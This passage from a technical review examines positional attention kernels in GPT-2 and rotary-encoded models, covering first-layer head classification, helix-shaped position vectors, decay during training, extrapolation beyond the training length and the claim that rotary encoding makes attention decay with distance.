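Two regularities in the trained vectors make a good approximation possible. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, showed that the position vectors have fairly constant lengths after the first 100 positions. They are also nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

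$$|e_j + p_j| \approx \sqrt{|e_j|^2 + |p_j|^2}$$

Since $|p_j|$ barely changes with $j$, moving a token to another position hardly changes its length. The content part can therefore use the length the token would have at the query's position $i$. The position part is harder to approximate, because the length of the token's own embedding still affects it. Gibson replaces that length with a constant $C$, the midpoint of the range of embedding lengths, and measures each position vector relative to the query's:

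$$E_j = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{(e_j + p_i) W_K}{|e_j + p_i|}, \qquad P_j = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{(p_j - p_i) W_K}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}}$$

Moving $p_i$ from the position part to the content part keeps $P_j$ small for tokens near the query, which receive most of the attention. If the position part contributes −0.5 to a nearby token's score instead of 5, the same variation in length changes the weight by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 8.

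Gibson checked the approximation by comparing its attention patterns with the true ones on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Gibson measured the gap with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. This equals the share of attention that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. If the true weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the approximate ones are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the differences sum to 0.10 and the distance is 0.05.

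The typical distance in GPT-2 Small was about 0.05, so the approximation puts 95% of the attention in the right place. That is accurate enough to describe where most of a head's attention goes, but it is weaker evidence about the far end of the curve. An exponential kernel with a decay length of 50 has only 5% of its weight more than 150 tokens back, so an approximation could misplace that entire tail and still be within 0.05. Gibson reports the figure only for heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which all have broad kernels.

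Some position schemes need no approximation. ALiBi's kernel is the softmax of its distance penalties. Gibson's method also applies directly to T5, a Google language model that adds a learned bias to each score according to distance. Rotary encoding is harder to handle, because a rotary head could give one word more weight than another at even positions and less at odd ones, in which case no single content factor would describe either word. Gibson's preliminary look at the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, did not rule this out.

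### Local, slow and near-uniform kernels

The first layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, numbered 0 to 11. With the query "the" at position 500, their kernels fall into three groups. Heads 3, 4 and 7 are local and put most of their weight on the last five or so tokens. Heads 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have kernels that decay slowly, over tens of tokens. Heads 5 and 11 have nearly uniform kernels.

The kernels tend to shift with the query, so a token ten places back gets about the same kernel weight from a query at position 400 as from one at position 500. GPT-2's design does not guarantee this consistency, because the model receives only absolute positions. The consistency justifies plotting the kernels against distance.

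A head's kernel can differ greatly from its actual attention. Head 5 has a nearly uniform kernel, but it gives almost all of its attention to copies of the current token because their content factors are so large. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports this reading with another method, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's output into many rarely active features. Of the 10 features examined for head 5, 9 pointed to repeated tokens.

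Head 1 also attends to copies, but its slowly decaying kernel limits it mostly to nearby ones, whereas head 5 can attend to them anywhere in the text. The evidence on head 1 is less clear, since its top six features in the autoencoder study are all variants of the word "of". The other six slow heads together build a running summary of recent text.

### How many tokens a kernel covers

Gibson summarises the breadth of a kernel with the effective token count:

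$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j \kappa_{ij}^2}$$

If a head attends equally to $m$ tokens, each weight is $1/m$, the squares sum to $1/m$, and $N = m$. The sum of squares also affects how much the softmax denominator varies from text to text. In a simple model with independently drawn tokens, a kernel with a higher $N$ averages over more content factors, so the denominator varies less.

For an exponential kernel, write $r = e^{-1/L}$ for the factor by which the weight falls with each token. In a long text the kernel weights are $(1-r)r^d$, and summing their squares gives

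$$\sum_{d=0}^{\infty} (1-r)^2 r^{2d} = \frac{(1-r)^2}{1-r^2} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The effective token count is therefore $(1+r)/(1-r)$, which is very close to $2L$ unless $L$ is small. With a decay length of 50, the kernel weight halves every 35 tokens, the last 50 tokens (including the query) hold 63% of the total weight, and the effective token count is 100.

Other kernels can have the same count with a different reach, as these calculated examples show:

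| Kernel, with 500 tokens in view | Effective token count | Weight on the last 50 tokens | Weight more than 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, decay length 2 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Exponential, decay length 50 | 100 | 63% | 13% |
| Equal over the last 100 tokens | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Proportional to 1/(d+1) | 28 | 66% | 23% |
| Equal over all 500 tokens | 500 | 10% | 80% |

The power-law kernel has a much lower count than the exponential with decay length 50, although it gives more weight to tokens over 100 places back. The count is lower because squaring the weights makes the few largest ones dominate the sum, and a power law's largest weights are right next to the query. The count is useful for sorting heads into local, slow and near uniform, but it can't be used to determine a kernel's shape or how far back a head can attend.

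### Other readings of the same weights

GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into two tokens, "sap" and "iens". Researchers believe that one of the main functions of a model's early layers is detokenization, which means putting such pieces back together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) studies detokenization in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by splitting each attention score into six terms.

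The six terms arise because the query is built from a token embedding, a position vector and a learned bias, and the key from a token embedding and a position vector. (The key also has a bias, but it adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the softmax.) Each term pairs one part of the query with one part of the key:

| Part of the query | Paired with the key's token | Paired with the key's position |
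|---|---|---|
| Token | Affinity between the two tokens | Small effect |
| Position | Small effect | Wave-like, with high scores near the query |
| Bias | General preference for some tokens | Rises roughly linearly towards the query |

Gibson's kernel is made up of the column for the key's position, and the content factor is made up of the column for the key's token. To handle layer normalisation, Kamoda and colleagues divide each term by the true scale of the tokens involved, so their terms add up to the exact score, but the position terms still vary somewhat with the token. Gibson's two parts separate cleanly, but their sum only approximates the score.

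Kamoda and colleagues measured the importance of each term by removing it and comparing the attention weights before and after. The term that pairs the query's token with the key's position contributed relatively little. The query token can change the shape of the kernel only through this term, so the result agrees with Gibson's finding that kernels depend only weakly on the query token.

They then applied the softmax to the sum of the other two position terms, with the query at position 500. The resulting weights were concentrated on nearby tokens, and the wave had almost disappeared. The average attention over real texts looked much the same in head 7, but not in head 1, because head 1 attends mainly to the query token itself. Token affinities in head 1 span about 150 points, compared with about 40 for the wave-like position term (both before dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$), so content outweighs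 position.

The content factor also includes a general preference for some tokens, regardless of the query. In head 7 this preference has a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rarer tokens tend to get more attention. In head 1 the correlation is −0.31.

To find out which heads help with detokenization, Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by their affinity with each possible current token, then compared each ranking with how often those tokens come directly before the current one in OpenWebText. For "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" first and "Al", as in "Aliens", second. They scored each head by AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

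*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* also works from the weights, but sorts the heads by hand according to the words they match. It finds the steepest position slopes in heads 3 and 7, followed by head 4. These are the three heads with local kernels. The table compares the three analyses.

| Head | Kernel (Gibson) | AUROC (Kamoda and colleagues) | Role (*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*) |
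|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Local | 0.63 | Completing words |
| 4 | Local | 0.69 | Completing words |
| 7 | Local | 0.88 | Completing words |
| 0 | Slow | 0.73 | Clarifying context |
| 1 | Slow | 0.40 | Finding the same token |
| 2 | Slow | 0.55 | Clarifying context |
| 6 | Slow | 0.79 | Completing words |
| 8 | Slow | 0.44 | Clarifying context |
| 9 | Slow | 0.40 | Uncertain |
| 10 | Slow | 0.62 | Finding the same token |
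| 5 | Near uniform | 0.29 | Finding the same token |
| 11 | Near uniform | 0.81 | Clarifying context (tentative) |

Local heads have an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.56 for slow heads, but the groups overlap a lot. Head 11 has a nearly uniform kernel and a higher AUROC than heads 3 and 4. We therefore can't infer which words a head matches from the positions it prefers, or the reverse. Both position and word matching matter for detokenization, because a strong affinity for "sap" only helps to rebuild "sapiens" if the head attends to the token directly before "iens". Head 11's kernel would do little to stop it from attending to an unrelated "sap" 300 tokens earlier.

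Head 6 may be an exception. According to *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, it mostly handles foreign names and programming syntax. A unit of code, such as a pair of brackets, can span many tokens, so a head that completes such units needs a gentler position slope than one that completes English words.

The analyses differ on head 5. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* finds a preference for the very start of the text, while Gibson's kernel for the head is nearly flat. Both could be right if the preference is weak or limited to the first few positions, but neither source gives the numbers needed to check this. Kamoda and colleagues found that the first position's vector has exceptionally high variance, which can produce a high score for the first token after layer normalisation. At later query positions, nearby tokens often score high enough to hide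 this effect.

### Is the slow decay exponential?

Gibson's October 2025 paper describes the broad kernels only as slowly decaying. Earlier that year, Gibson had described six of them as decaying exponentially over about 50 tokens. Neither description includes a fitted curve, a decay length or a comparison with a power law, so "exponential" was a judgement from the plots.

"Over about 50 tokens" is also ambiguous. It could mean a decay length of 50, in which case 37% of the kernel weight lies more than 50 tokens back and the effective token count is 100. Or it could mean that only 5% of the weight lies beyond 50 tokens, which makes the decay length about 17 and the effective token count about 33.

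The kernel is still better than the raw profiles of the previous section for testing for exponential decay, because it removes the effects of content and head averaging. It is exponential exactly when the position scores fall linearly with distance. Kamoda and colleagues and *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* both found a roughly linear bias term, which would produce an exponential if it acted alone. However, the latter also reports that the position-position term steepens the slope mainly for the most recent tokens. A kernel with this extra steepness would resemble a stretched exponential, the curve that best fitted most of Lu's raw profiles in GPT-2 Medium.

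This is only suggestive, because the two results concern different models and content affects Lu's profiles. Fitting the kernels directly would take little compute, since all the experiments in Gibson's paper took less than ten minutes on one GPU. Until someone does this, the evidence supports slow decay that is roughly exponential over some range, but doesn't determine the exact curve.

### Estimating kernels in later layers

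After the first layer, a token's state also contains the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward networks, so the weights alone no longer provide a split. Gibson's estimate for later layers uses averages instead. The model processes about 500 texts from OpenWebText, and averaging each head's keys at each position gives

$$\overline{k_j} = P_j + \overline{E_j}$$

If the average content is the same at every position, $\overline{E_j}$ is a constant vector, so it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and cancels in the softmax. We can then compute the kernel for any chosen query from the average keys.

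The first token violates this assumption. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in the later layers of GPT-2, the key at the first position tends to point in the same direction as the query's learned bias, while keys at other positions tend to point away from it. The first token's high score therefore comes from its role as an attention sink, and including it in the kernel would make attention appear to favor very distant tokens. Gibson leaves out roughly the first five positions for this reason.

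Gibson used this method to draw heatmaps of the effective token count for every head in the four sizes of GPT-2 and in a small model trained on children's stories. In GPT-2 Small, many heads in the third and fourth layers are local. The second layer has more slow and near-uniform heads, and many of them barely respond to content. GPT-2 Medium shows a similar pattern, and GPT-2 XL does to some extent.

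In GPT-2 Small, heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 stand out for their nearly uniform positional kernels (the first number is the layer, counted from 0). All three are induction heads, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* independently identifies 5.1 and 5.5 as such. An induction head has to find a repetition wherever it occurs, so one would expect its kernel to be flat.

The heatmaps are less suitable for comparing models because Gibson placed the query at position 512 in GPT-2 Small, 256 in Medium and XL, and 128 in Large. The effective token count can't exceed the number of tokens the query can attend to, so a near-uniform head in Large gets a much lower count than one in Small.

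Gibson regards the later-layer kernels as heuristics and did not test whether average content stays constant across positions. It may vary, since news articles, for example, open with headlines and names before moving on to ordinary prose. Any such trend would appear in the kernel as a preference for position. Later layers may also represent position in ways that vary between texts, for example by tracking which sentence a token belongs to. Token 200 may be in the eighth sentence of one text and the fifteenth of another, so averaging over texts would blur this signal. The kernel of a head that attended only within the current sentence would then look much flatter than it should.

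The local kernels are therefore more reliable than the near-uniform ones. Neither problem would easily create a narrow peak that follows the query, but a flat kernel could mean either that a head ignores distance or that averaging has erased the position signal it uses. The induction heads' known behaviour supports the first explanation. For other near-uniform heads, comparing the kernel with real attention patterns, as Gibson did in the first layer, would help distinguish the two.

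### Separating position and content by experiment

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) avoids the assumption about average content by rearranging the tokens and checking whether a head's attention stays at the same positions or follows the tokens to their new ones. In models with rotary encoding, heads in early layers mostly behave positionally, while heads in late layers more often follow the tokens. Heads that spread their attention almost evenly are hard to classify with this method too, because their pattern looks about the same in either case and they score high for both behaviors.

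*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) scrambled the words in its texts and measured how much each position contributed to next-word prediction in each layer of four models. The positional profiles before and after scrambling had a correlation above 0.99, which is strong evidence that the models have positional preferences that don't depend on how writers arrange words. These measurements cover whole layers in short texts, so they don't validate the kernel of any particular head.

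*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* instead averages a head's attention for each pair of vocabulary tokens, regardless of where they occur, and measures how far the head departs from that average on real text. Heads with large departures include induction heads, which depend on the particular context, and heads that attend by position. A large departure therefore shows that token identity alone isn't enough to predict a head's attention, and a positional kernel can help show whether position accounts for the rest.

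All of these methods treat the head or the layer as the unit of analysis, but a positional preference can be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weight matrices into smaller components and finds one query component and one key component that together raise attention scores at short distances. Both are strongest in the model's main previous-token head, but they also appear to contribute to similar behaviour in other heads. Heads with similar kernels, such as the slow heads in GPT-2 Small, may share part of the mechanism that produces those kernels.

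## How learned position vectors produce decay

GPT-2 starts training with random position vectors, and nothing in its design makes the vector for position 40 resemble the one for position 41. Unlike a model with ALiBi, it has to learn any preference for nearby tokens. The decay in its first-layer kernels, and their consistent shape across query positions, must therefore come from the trained position vectors and the query-key matrices applied to them.

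### The shape of the trained vectors

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three directions account for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 Small's position vectors. When plotted along those directions, successive positions lie next to each other on a smooth helix. The first and last positions don't fit this pattern. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted have a clear helix, including five that Stanford researchers trained, but GPT-2 XL does not. A much smaller model in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* also has a helix.

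Yedidia showed in reply to a comment that token embeddings vary mostly outside the helix's three dimensions. This fits Gibson's finding that token embeddings and position vectors are nearly perpendicular.

The vectors also come to encode distance consistently. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, took the dot product of every pair of position vectors in several models. If the dot product depends only on distance, the table of results is constant along each diagonal. This pattern was clearer in the newer, better models, and in versions of ALBERT it grew stronger with longer training. They then replaced every word embedding with the vocabulary average and computed ALBERT's first-layer attention scores. These also depended mainly on distance, and in the heads they plotted, the scores peaked at short distances.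 ALBERT has no causal mask, so a mask can't explain this result.

If position vectors mostly provide distance, a function of distance should be able to replace them. Wennberg and Henter tested this by removing ALBERT's position vectors and adding a learned function of distance to the attention scores. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 83.8% with the original vectors, 78.8% with no position information and 81.6% with the distance function. On SST-2, a sentiment test, the corresponding accuracies were 92.9%, 85.1% and 86.0%, so the function recovered much less of the loss. Wennberg and Henter only fine-tuned the altered models, which had learned to use the original vectors during pretraining, so a model trained with the function from the start might do better.

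### Why a helix?

Yedidia left this question open, but the comments on the post contain a plausible answer. Rotating a circle by a fixed angle moves every point on it the same number of steps, so a single query-key matrix can direct attention back by the same number of tokens from any position.

If the position vectors lay on a straight line through the origin, the decay length would depend on the query's position. With the vector for position $j$ equal to $j$ times some fixed vector, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ would be proportional to $i \times j$, so it would change ten times as fast with $j$ for a query at position 1,000 as for one at position 100. A line long enough to keep 1,024 positions apart would also have very long vectors at one end, and layer normalisation removes most differences in length. One commenter suggested that the curve has to bend for this reason.

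Wave-like position vectors may have a more general explanation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study words that lie along a scale, such as months or years. They prove that if how often two such words occur together depends only on the interval between them, word-embedding models learn vectors whose components are sine waves. Position vectors might become wave-like for a similar reason if prediction depends mostly on the distance between tokens. But this is only an analogy, because the proof concerns models that learn from co-occurrence counts, and GPT-2's position vectors are not trained that way.

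### What smoothness contributes

If two position vectors have the same length $R$, their dot product is

$$p_i \cdot p_j = R^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|p_i - p_j|^2$$

A vector therefore has its largest dot product with itself, and the dot product falls as the gap between the vectors widens. On a smooth curve, the vectors for neighbouring positions are close together, so the dot product falls gradually with token distance until the curve bends back. In the two-layer model, the dot products fall with distance at first and then oscillate. Gibson found that the lengths of GPT-2's vectors are fairly stable after the first 100 positions, so they approximately meet the equal-length condition.

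A head that compared raw position vectors would therefore favour nearby tokens without learning anything further. Real heads multiply the vectors by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ before comparing them. The scores still vary smoothly, because a matrix turns one smooth curve into another, but their peak can move. A matrix that reversed every direction would give the nearest tokens the lowest scores. Smoothness makes local attention easy to learn, but the query-key matrices determine whether a head attends locally. In GPT-2 Small, heads 5 and 11 of the first layer receive the same position vectors as the other ten heads but have nearly uniform kernels.

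### From a helix to an exponential

The derivation below illustrates what a helix can produce. It is not a measurement of GPT-2's heads.

Consider only the circular part of the helix, and let $\omega$ be the angle between successive positions, so that position $j$ is at angle $\omega j$. Suppose a head's query-key matrices turn the query's point by an angle $\phi$ and scale the result. The dot product of two points on a circle depends on the cosine of the angle between them, so the position score is

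$$s(d) = A\cos(\omega d + \phi)$$

The two absolute positions have dropped out, and only the distance $d$ remains. When $\omega d$ is small,

$$s(d) \approx A\cos\phi - (A\omega\sin\phi)\,d - \tfrac{1}{2}(A\omega^2\cos\phi)\,d^2$$

The first term is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. The second is linear in $d$, which makes the weights decay exponentially with decay length

$$L = \frac{1}{A\omega\sin\phi}$$

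The third term bends the curve. It vanishes when $\phi$ is 90°, so the decay stays nearly exponential over the longest range of distances. When $\phi$ is zero, the linear term vanishes instead, and the weights follow a bell curve that is almost flat near the query.

The phase $\phi$ determines where the cosine peaks. With a positive phase, the peak falls after the query, where the causal mask hides it, so only the slope leading up to it affects the head's attention. With zero phase, the peak is at the query itself. With a small negative phase, it is a few tokens before the query. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a head with a small negative phase, which favours the token two places before the query.

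The table compares an exponential with two cosines. The circle completes a turn every 500 tokens, and $A = 1.59$, which gives a decay length of 50 when the phase is 90°. Each column shows the weight relative to its value at distance 0.

| Distance | Exponential, L = 50 | Cosine, phase 90° | Cosine, phase 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
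| 100 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

With a phase of 90°, the cosine is hard to distinguish from an exponential up to about 50 tokens. It reaches its lowest point at 125 tokens, a quarter of the way around the circle, and then rises. Beyond 250 tokens the weight would be higher than at distance 0, so a circle alone can't explain a kernel that stays low at long distances.

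The axis of the helix can produce decay. If the position vectors advance along the axis at a steady rate, and the query has a constant component in that direction, for example from its learned bias, then the score gains a term $cj$. Since $j = i - d$, this term equals $ci - cd$. The $ci$ part is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves an exact exponential with decay length $1/c$. The term $cj$ doesn't depend on the query's position. It gives later tokens higher scores, and this becomes decay with distance because the causal mask makes the query the last token in view.

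In Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of the first layer, the roughly linear bias term may hide the wave by lowering the scores of its distant peaks enough to make their weights negligible.

Karkada and colleagues also derive the mix of waves needed for similarity to decay exactly exponentially with distance. The squared amplitude of the component with frequency $k$ is proportional to $1/(1 + \sigma^2k^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the decay length. This falls slowly as $k$ grows, so a sharp exponential peak needs many frequencies. Most of the variance in GPT-2's position vectors lies in three dimensions, which can represent very few frequencies. The vectors' raw dot products should therefore have a rounded peak, and a head with an exponential kernel probably gets that shape from a phase shift or a linear term.

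### Averaging the position vectors

Yedidia later tested how precise GPT-2 Small's position vectors need to be by dividing the 1,024 positions into groups of 5, 10 or 20 and replacing each position's vector with its group's average. On a prompt that called for repeating an earlier word, the model still gave the right word a probability above 99%. Performance began to break down with groups of about 50 to 100. With groups of ten, the three main previous-token heads (2.2, 3.3 and 4.11) kept almost the same attention patterns, even though neighbouring positions usually had identical vectors.

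A commenter asked for the same plots for all 144 heads and was surprised by how little most heads in the first two layers seemed to use the position vectors. Yedidia said that averaging made little difference to most heads but was important for heads 0.4 and 0.7.

Those are two of the three local heads in the first layer, and they probably stand out because their weights decay over so few positions. In a group of ten, the average vector represents a point at most 4.5 positions from a token's true position. If a kernel has a decay length of 50, an error of 4.5 positions changes a weight by at most about 9%. If the decay length is 2, the same error can change the weight by a factor of 9. The pattern of a slowly decaying head would therefore look almost the same after averaging even if its decay came entirely from the position vectors. The experiment shows that most heads don't need these vectors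 to distinguish neighbouring positions, but it doesn't show that the heads don't use the vectors at all. The prompt is also easy, so the probability could stay near 100% even if averaging did considerable damage.

The previous-token heads do need fine position information, so they must get it elsewhere. Yedidia proposed that early heads with near-uniform attention create it. The causal mask makes each token average over a different set of earlier tokens, and the result could give later heads the token's position. To isolate this signal, Yedidia filled the context with 1,024 copies of one token, so any difference between states had to come from position. In the third layer, these states formed a second helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the first. Averaging this internal signal in groups of ten just before head 2.2 badly disrupted the head's pattern.

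Head 2.2 uses the second helix much as the derivation suggests. Near the query, its scores rise towards later tokens, and the mask removes everything after the query. The current token would then score highest, but the head gives low scores to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token scores highest instead. Yedidia noted that the head weakens when the same token appears twice in a row, because the previous token then matches as well.

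Head 4.11 works differently. Its scores already peak at the previous token, and averaging the internal position signal just before it did little damage. Yedidia also stopped every fifth token from attending to the one before it in the first four layers, which disrupted 4.11's pattern. This is good evidence that 4.11 relies on the output of earlier heads, but weaker evidence for the role of near-uniform heads, because the same change also disabled the earlier previous-token heads at those positions.

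### Decay during training

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small and Medium models from scratch and measured attention scores during training. Their test prompt listed 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated them in the same order. For each token in the second half, they found its earlier copy and averaged the scores of the tokens at each lag, meaning the number of places before or after that copy. The random order removes most of the effect of related words being close together.

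The copies are always 500 positions apart, so a token at lag $l$ is at distance $500 - l$ from the query. The researchers identified induction heads by a peak in the score just after the earlier copy. To measure recency in these heads, they left out lags from −50 to 50, where matching affects the scores, and fitted a straight line to the rest. The slope gives a decay length.

| Training step | Average recency slope | Induction heads |
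|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 0.0018 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 0.0032 | 19 |
| 4,000 | 0.0029 | 20 |

These results are for the small model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The four "induction heads" at step 0 met the criterion by chance, because the model's weights were still random. The slope then grew and levelled off at around 3,000 steps, while the position vectors of nearby positions became more alike. If the scores are the ones that enter the softmax, the final slope corresponds to a decay length of about 345 tokens, far longer than the about 50 tokens suggested for the slow first-layer heads, as one would expect of induction heads.

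Mistry and colleagues also fitted an exponential to the scores just after the earlier copy and found a typical time constant of 2 to 4 tokens. This constant describes how precisely a head locates the match, not how attention decays with distance from the query.

The researchers then trained versions of the small model with the position vectors multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. With a factor of 0, which removes the vectors, only six heads met the criterion for induction heads, and their average recency slope was 0. Several other heads still had a weak preference for recent tokens, which the researchers think may come from the causal mask. The other factors gave slopes between 0.0029 and 0.0053. These are harder to interpret because training can partly undo the scaling by making the vectors longer or shorter.

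The learned vectors seem to cause most of the decay in these heads, but the model predicted Wikipedia text equally well without them, with a perplexity of 19.8 in both versions. This agrees with the small gap that Haviv and colleagues found at a much larger scale. The comparison of slopes is less certain because it uses averages over six heads in one model and twenty in another.

A straight line also did not fit every model. When the researchers trained models on larger samples of web text, the induction heads' scores often varied with distance in more complicated ways, and the researchers did not calculate a recency slope. Exponential decay may therefore describe induction heads reasonably well in the WikiText models but poorly in models of the same design trained on other data.

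### Positions beyond the training length

A decay rule that depends only on distance should work in a text of any length. Learned vectors can't guarantee this because training adjusts only the vectors for positions that occur in the training texts. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* demonstrates the problem with a one-layer model that has to copy the token a fixed number of places back. The model was trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens but had position vectors for longer ones.

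With learned vectors, accuracy was perfect up to 16 tokens and fell to about 7% at longer lengths, where guessing would give 5%. With rotary encoding, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens. The learned vectors beyond position 16 had received no training signal, so they stayed at their random starting values, or shrank towards zero if training penalised large weights. The head attended to a fixed position inside the trained range instead of following the query.

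A two-layer model that had to copy at every position reached 37% accuracy on 48-token sequences with learned vectors, compared with 100% with rotary encoding. The learned-vector model was accurate at the trained positions, a third of the sequence, but fell to chance at the rest. So even when learned vectors produce a rule that looks purely relative, the rule may hold only where the vectors have been trained.

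BERT shows signs of the same problem. Its developers trained it on short texts before longer ones, and Wennberg and Henter attribute irregularities in its position vectors beyond position 128 to too little training. GPT-2 has no vectors for positions beyond 1,024.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* tried three ways of reusing the trained vectors at new positions in the copying task: interpolating between them, rescaling the position numbers, and repeating the last trained vector. Accuracy stayed at chance with all three. The paper cites earlier work with a more effective method, which assigns short training texts random position numbers from a longer range so that all the vectors are trained.

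Heads whose attention decays slowly might tolerate interpolation better than these results suggest. Spreading GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors over 2,048 positions would halve the angle between neighbours on the helix. A head that attends two tokens back would then attend four tokens back and fail at its task. If a head's decay length were 50 tokens, it would double to 100, but the head would still favour recent text. The copying task can't test this because it requires attending to one exact token.

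## How rotary encoding produces decay, and when it does not

Unlike GPT-2's learned position vectors, rotary encoding (RoPE) makes every attention score depend directly on the distance between the two tokens. How the score changes with distance also depends on the queries and keys the model learns, so the same rotations can produce a steady decline, a peak a few tokens back or almost no change.

### The score as a sum of cosines

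Rotary encoding splits the entries of each query and key into pairs, so a head with 128 entries has 64 pairs. Each pair is a point on a plane, and the model rotates it by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. With $h$ pairs numbered from 0, the frequencies are

$$\omega_n = b^{-n/h}$$

where the base $b$ is usually 10,000. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens. The slowest of 64 pairs needs about 54,000 tokens.

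The dot product of two points on a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation adds $\omega_n i$ to the query's angle and $\omega_n j$ to the key's, so the angle between them changes by $\omega_n d$. Adding up the pairs gives the score:

$$s(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} A_n \cos(\omega_n d + \phi_n)$$

The amplitude $A_n$ is the product of the two lengths, and the phase $\phi_n$ is the angle between query and key before rotation. Each term looks like the score derived above for GPT-2's helix, except that its amplitude and phase depend on the query and key instead of being the same for all tokens.

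### The original claim

Su and colleagues argued that these rotations make attention scores decay with distance, which suits language because distant words tend to be less closely connected. They derived only an upper bound on the size of the score. The bound is the product of a factor that depends on the query and key and a sum that depends on distance alone. They plotted the sum to show that it tends to shrink as distance grows.

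A score doesn't have to fall with distance just because the upper bound on its magnitude does. The bound limits negative scores as well as positive ones, so a token with a strongly negative score at short range could move towards zero, and gain attention, as it gets farther away.

Decay of the score itself requires the stronger assumption that the query and key point in the same direction in every pair of dimensions. All the phases are then zero and every cosine starts at its maximum of 1, so rotation can only lower the score from its value at distance 0.

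### The curve for aligned queries and keys

Suppose that the phases are all zero and the amplitudes are all equal. The score is then its value at distance 0, written $S$, times the average of $\cos(\omega_n d)$ over the pairs. The frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so an integral approximates the average, a method that Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, use for rotary scores:

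$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{n=0}^{h-1} \cos(\omega_n d) \;\approx\; \int_{1/b}^{1} \frac{\cos(\omega d)}{\omega \ln b}\, d\omega \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\ln d + 0.58}{\ln b}$$

The last step holds when $d$ is well above 1 and well below $b$. By distance $d$, pairs with frequencies far above $1/d$ have turned many times, so their cosines roughly cancel, while pairs with frequencies far below $1/d$ have barely turned and still contribute almost 1 each. With a base of 10,000, every doubling of the distance moves another 7.5% of the pairs from the second group to the first.

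The score therefore falls in proportion to the logarithm of distance, and the attention weight follows a power law:

$$\exp(s(d)) \;\propto\; d^{-S/\ln b}$$

With a base of 10,000, $\ln b$ is 9.21, so a query and key that score 9.21 at distance 0 have an exponent of 1. A pair that scores half as much has an exponent of 0.5. The decay is therefore steepest for the keys that match the query best, whereas ALiBi subtracts the same penalty from every token at a given distance. Raising the base to 500,000, as in Llama 3, lowers an exponent of 1 to 0.70.

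The table below gives values calculated from the integral with $S = 9.21$. Weights are relative to the weight at distance 10. The exponential matches the aligned curve at distances 10 and 100. The last column keeps the same amplitudes but sets every phase to −90°.

| Distance | Average cosine | Weight, aligned | 10/d | Exponential | Weight, phases −90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
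| 20 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.83 |

The aligned weight stays close to $10/d$ over two orders of magnitude, while the exponential drops to nearly zero. Changing the phases alone removes almost all of the decay. Liu and colleagues add heads of this kind to a model by rotating each query by 90 degrees. In trained models with 376 million and 776 million parameters, these heads attended more to the start of the text than the ordinary heads did.

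Dangal and Shakya found that average attention weights in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which uses rotary encoding, decay roughly as a power law with distance. This isn't evidence for the aligned curve, because averaging over heads can produce the same shape.

### A peak at any distance

Barbero and colleagues object that aligned queries and keys are a special case. They prove that for any non-zero query and any distance $r$, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. The key is a copy of the query with each pair turned by $\omega_n r$. This sets the phases to $-\omega_n r$, and the unscaled score becomes

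$$\sum_{n=0}^{h-1} |q^{(n)}|^2 \cos(\omega_n (d - r))$$

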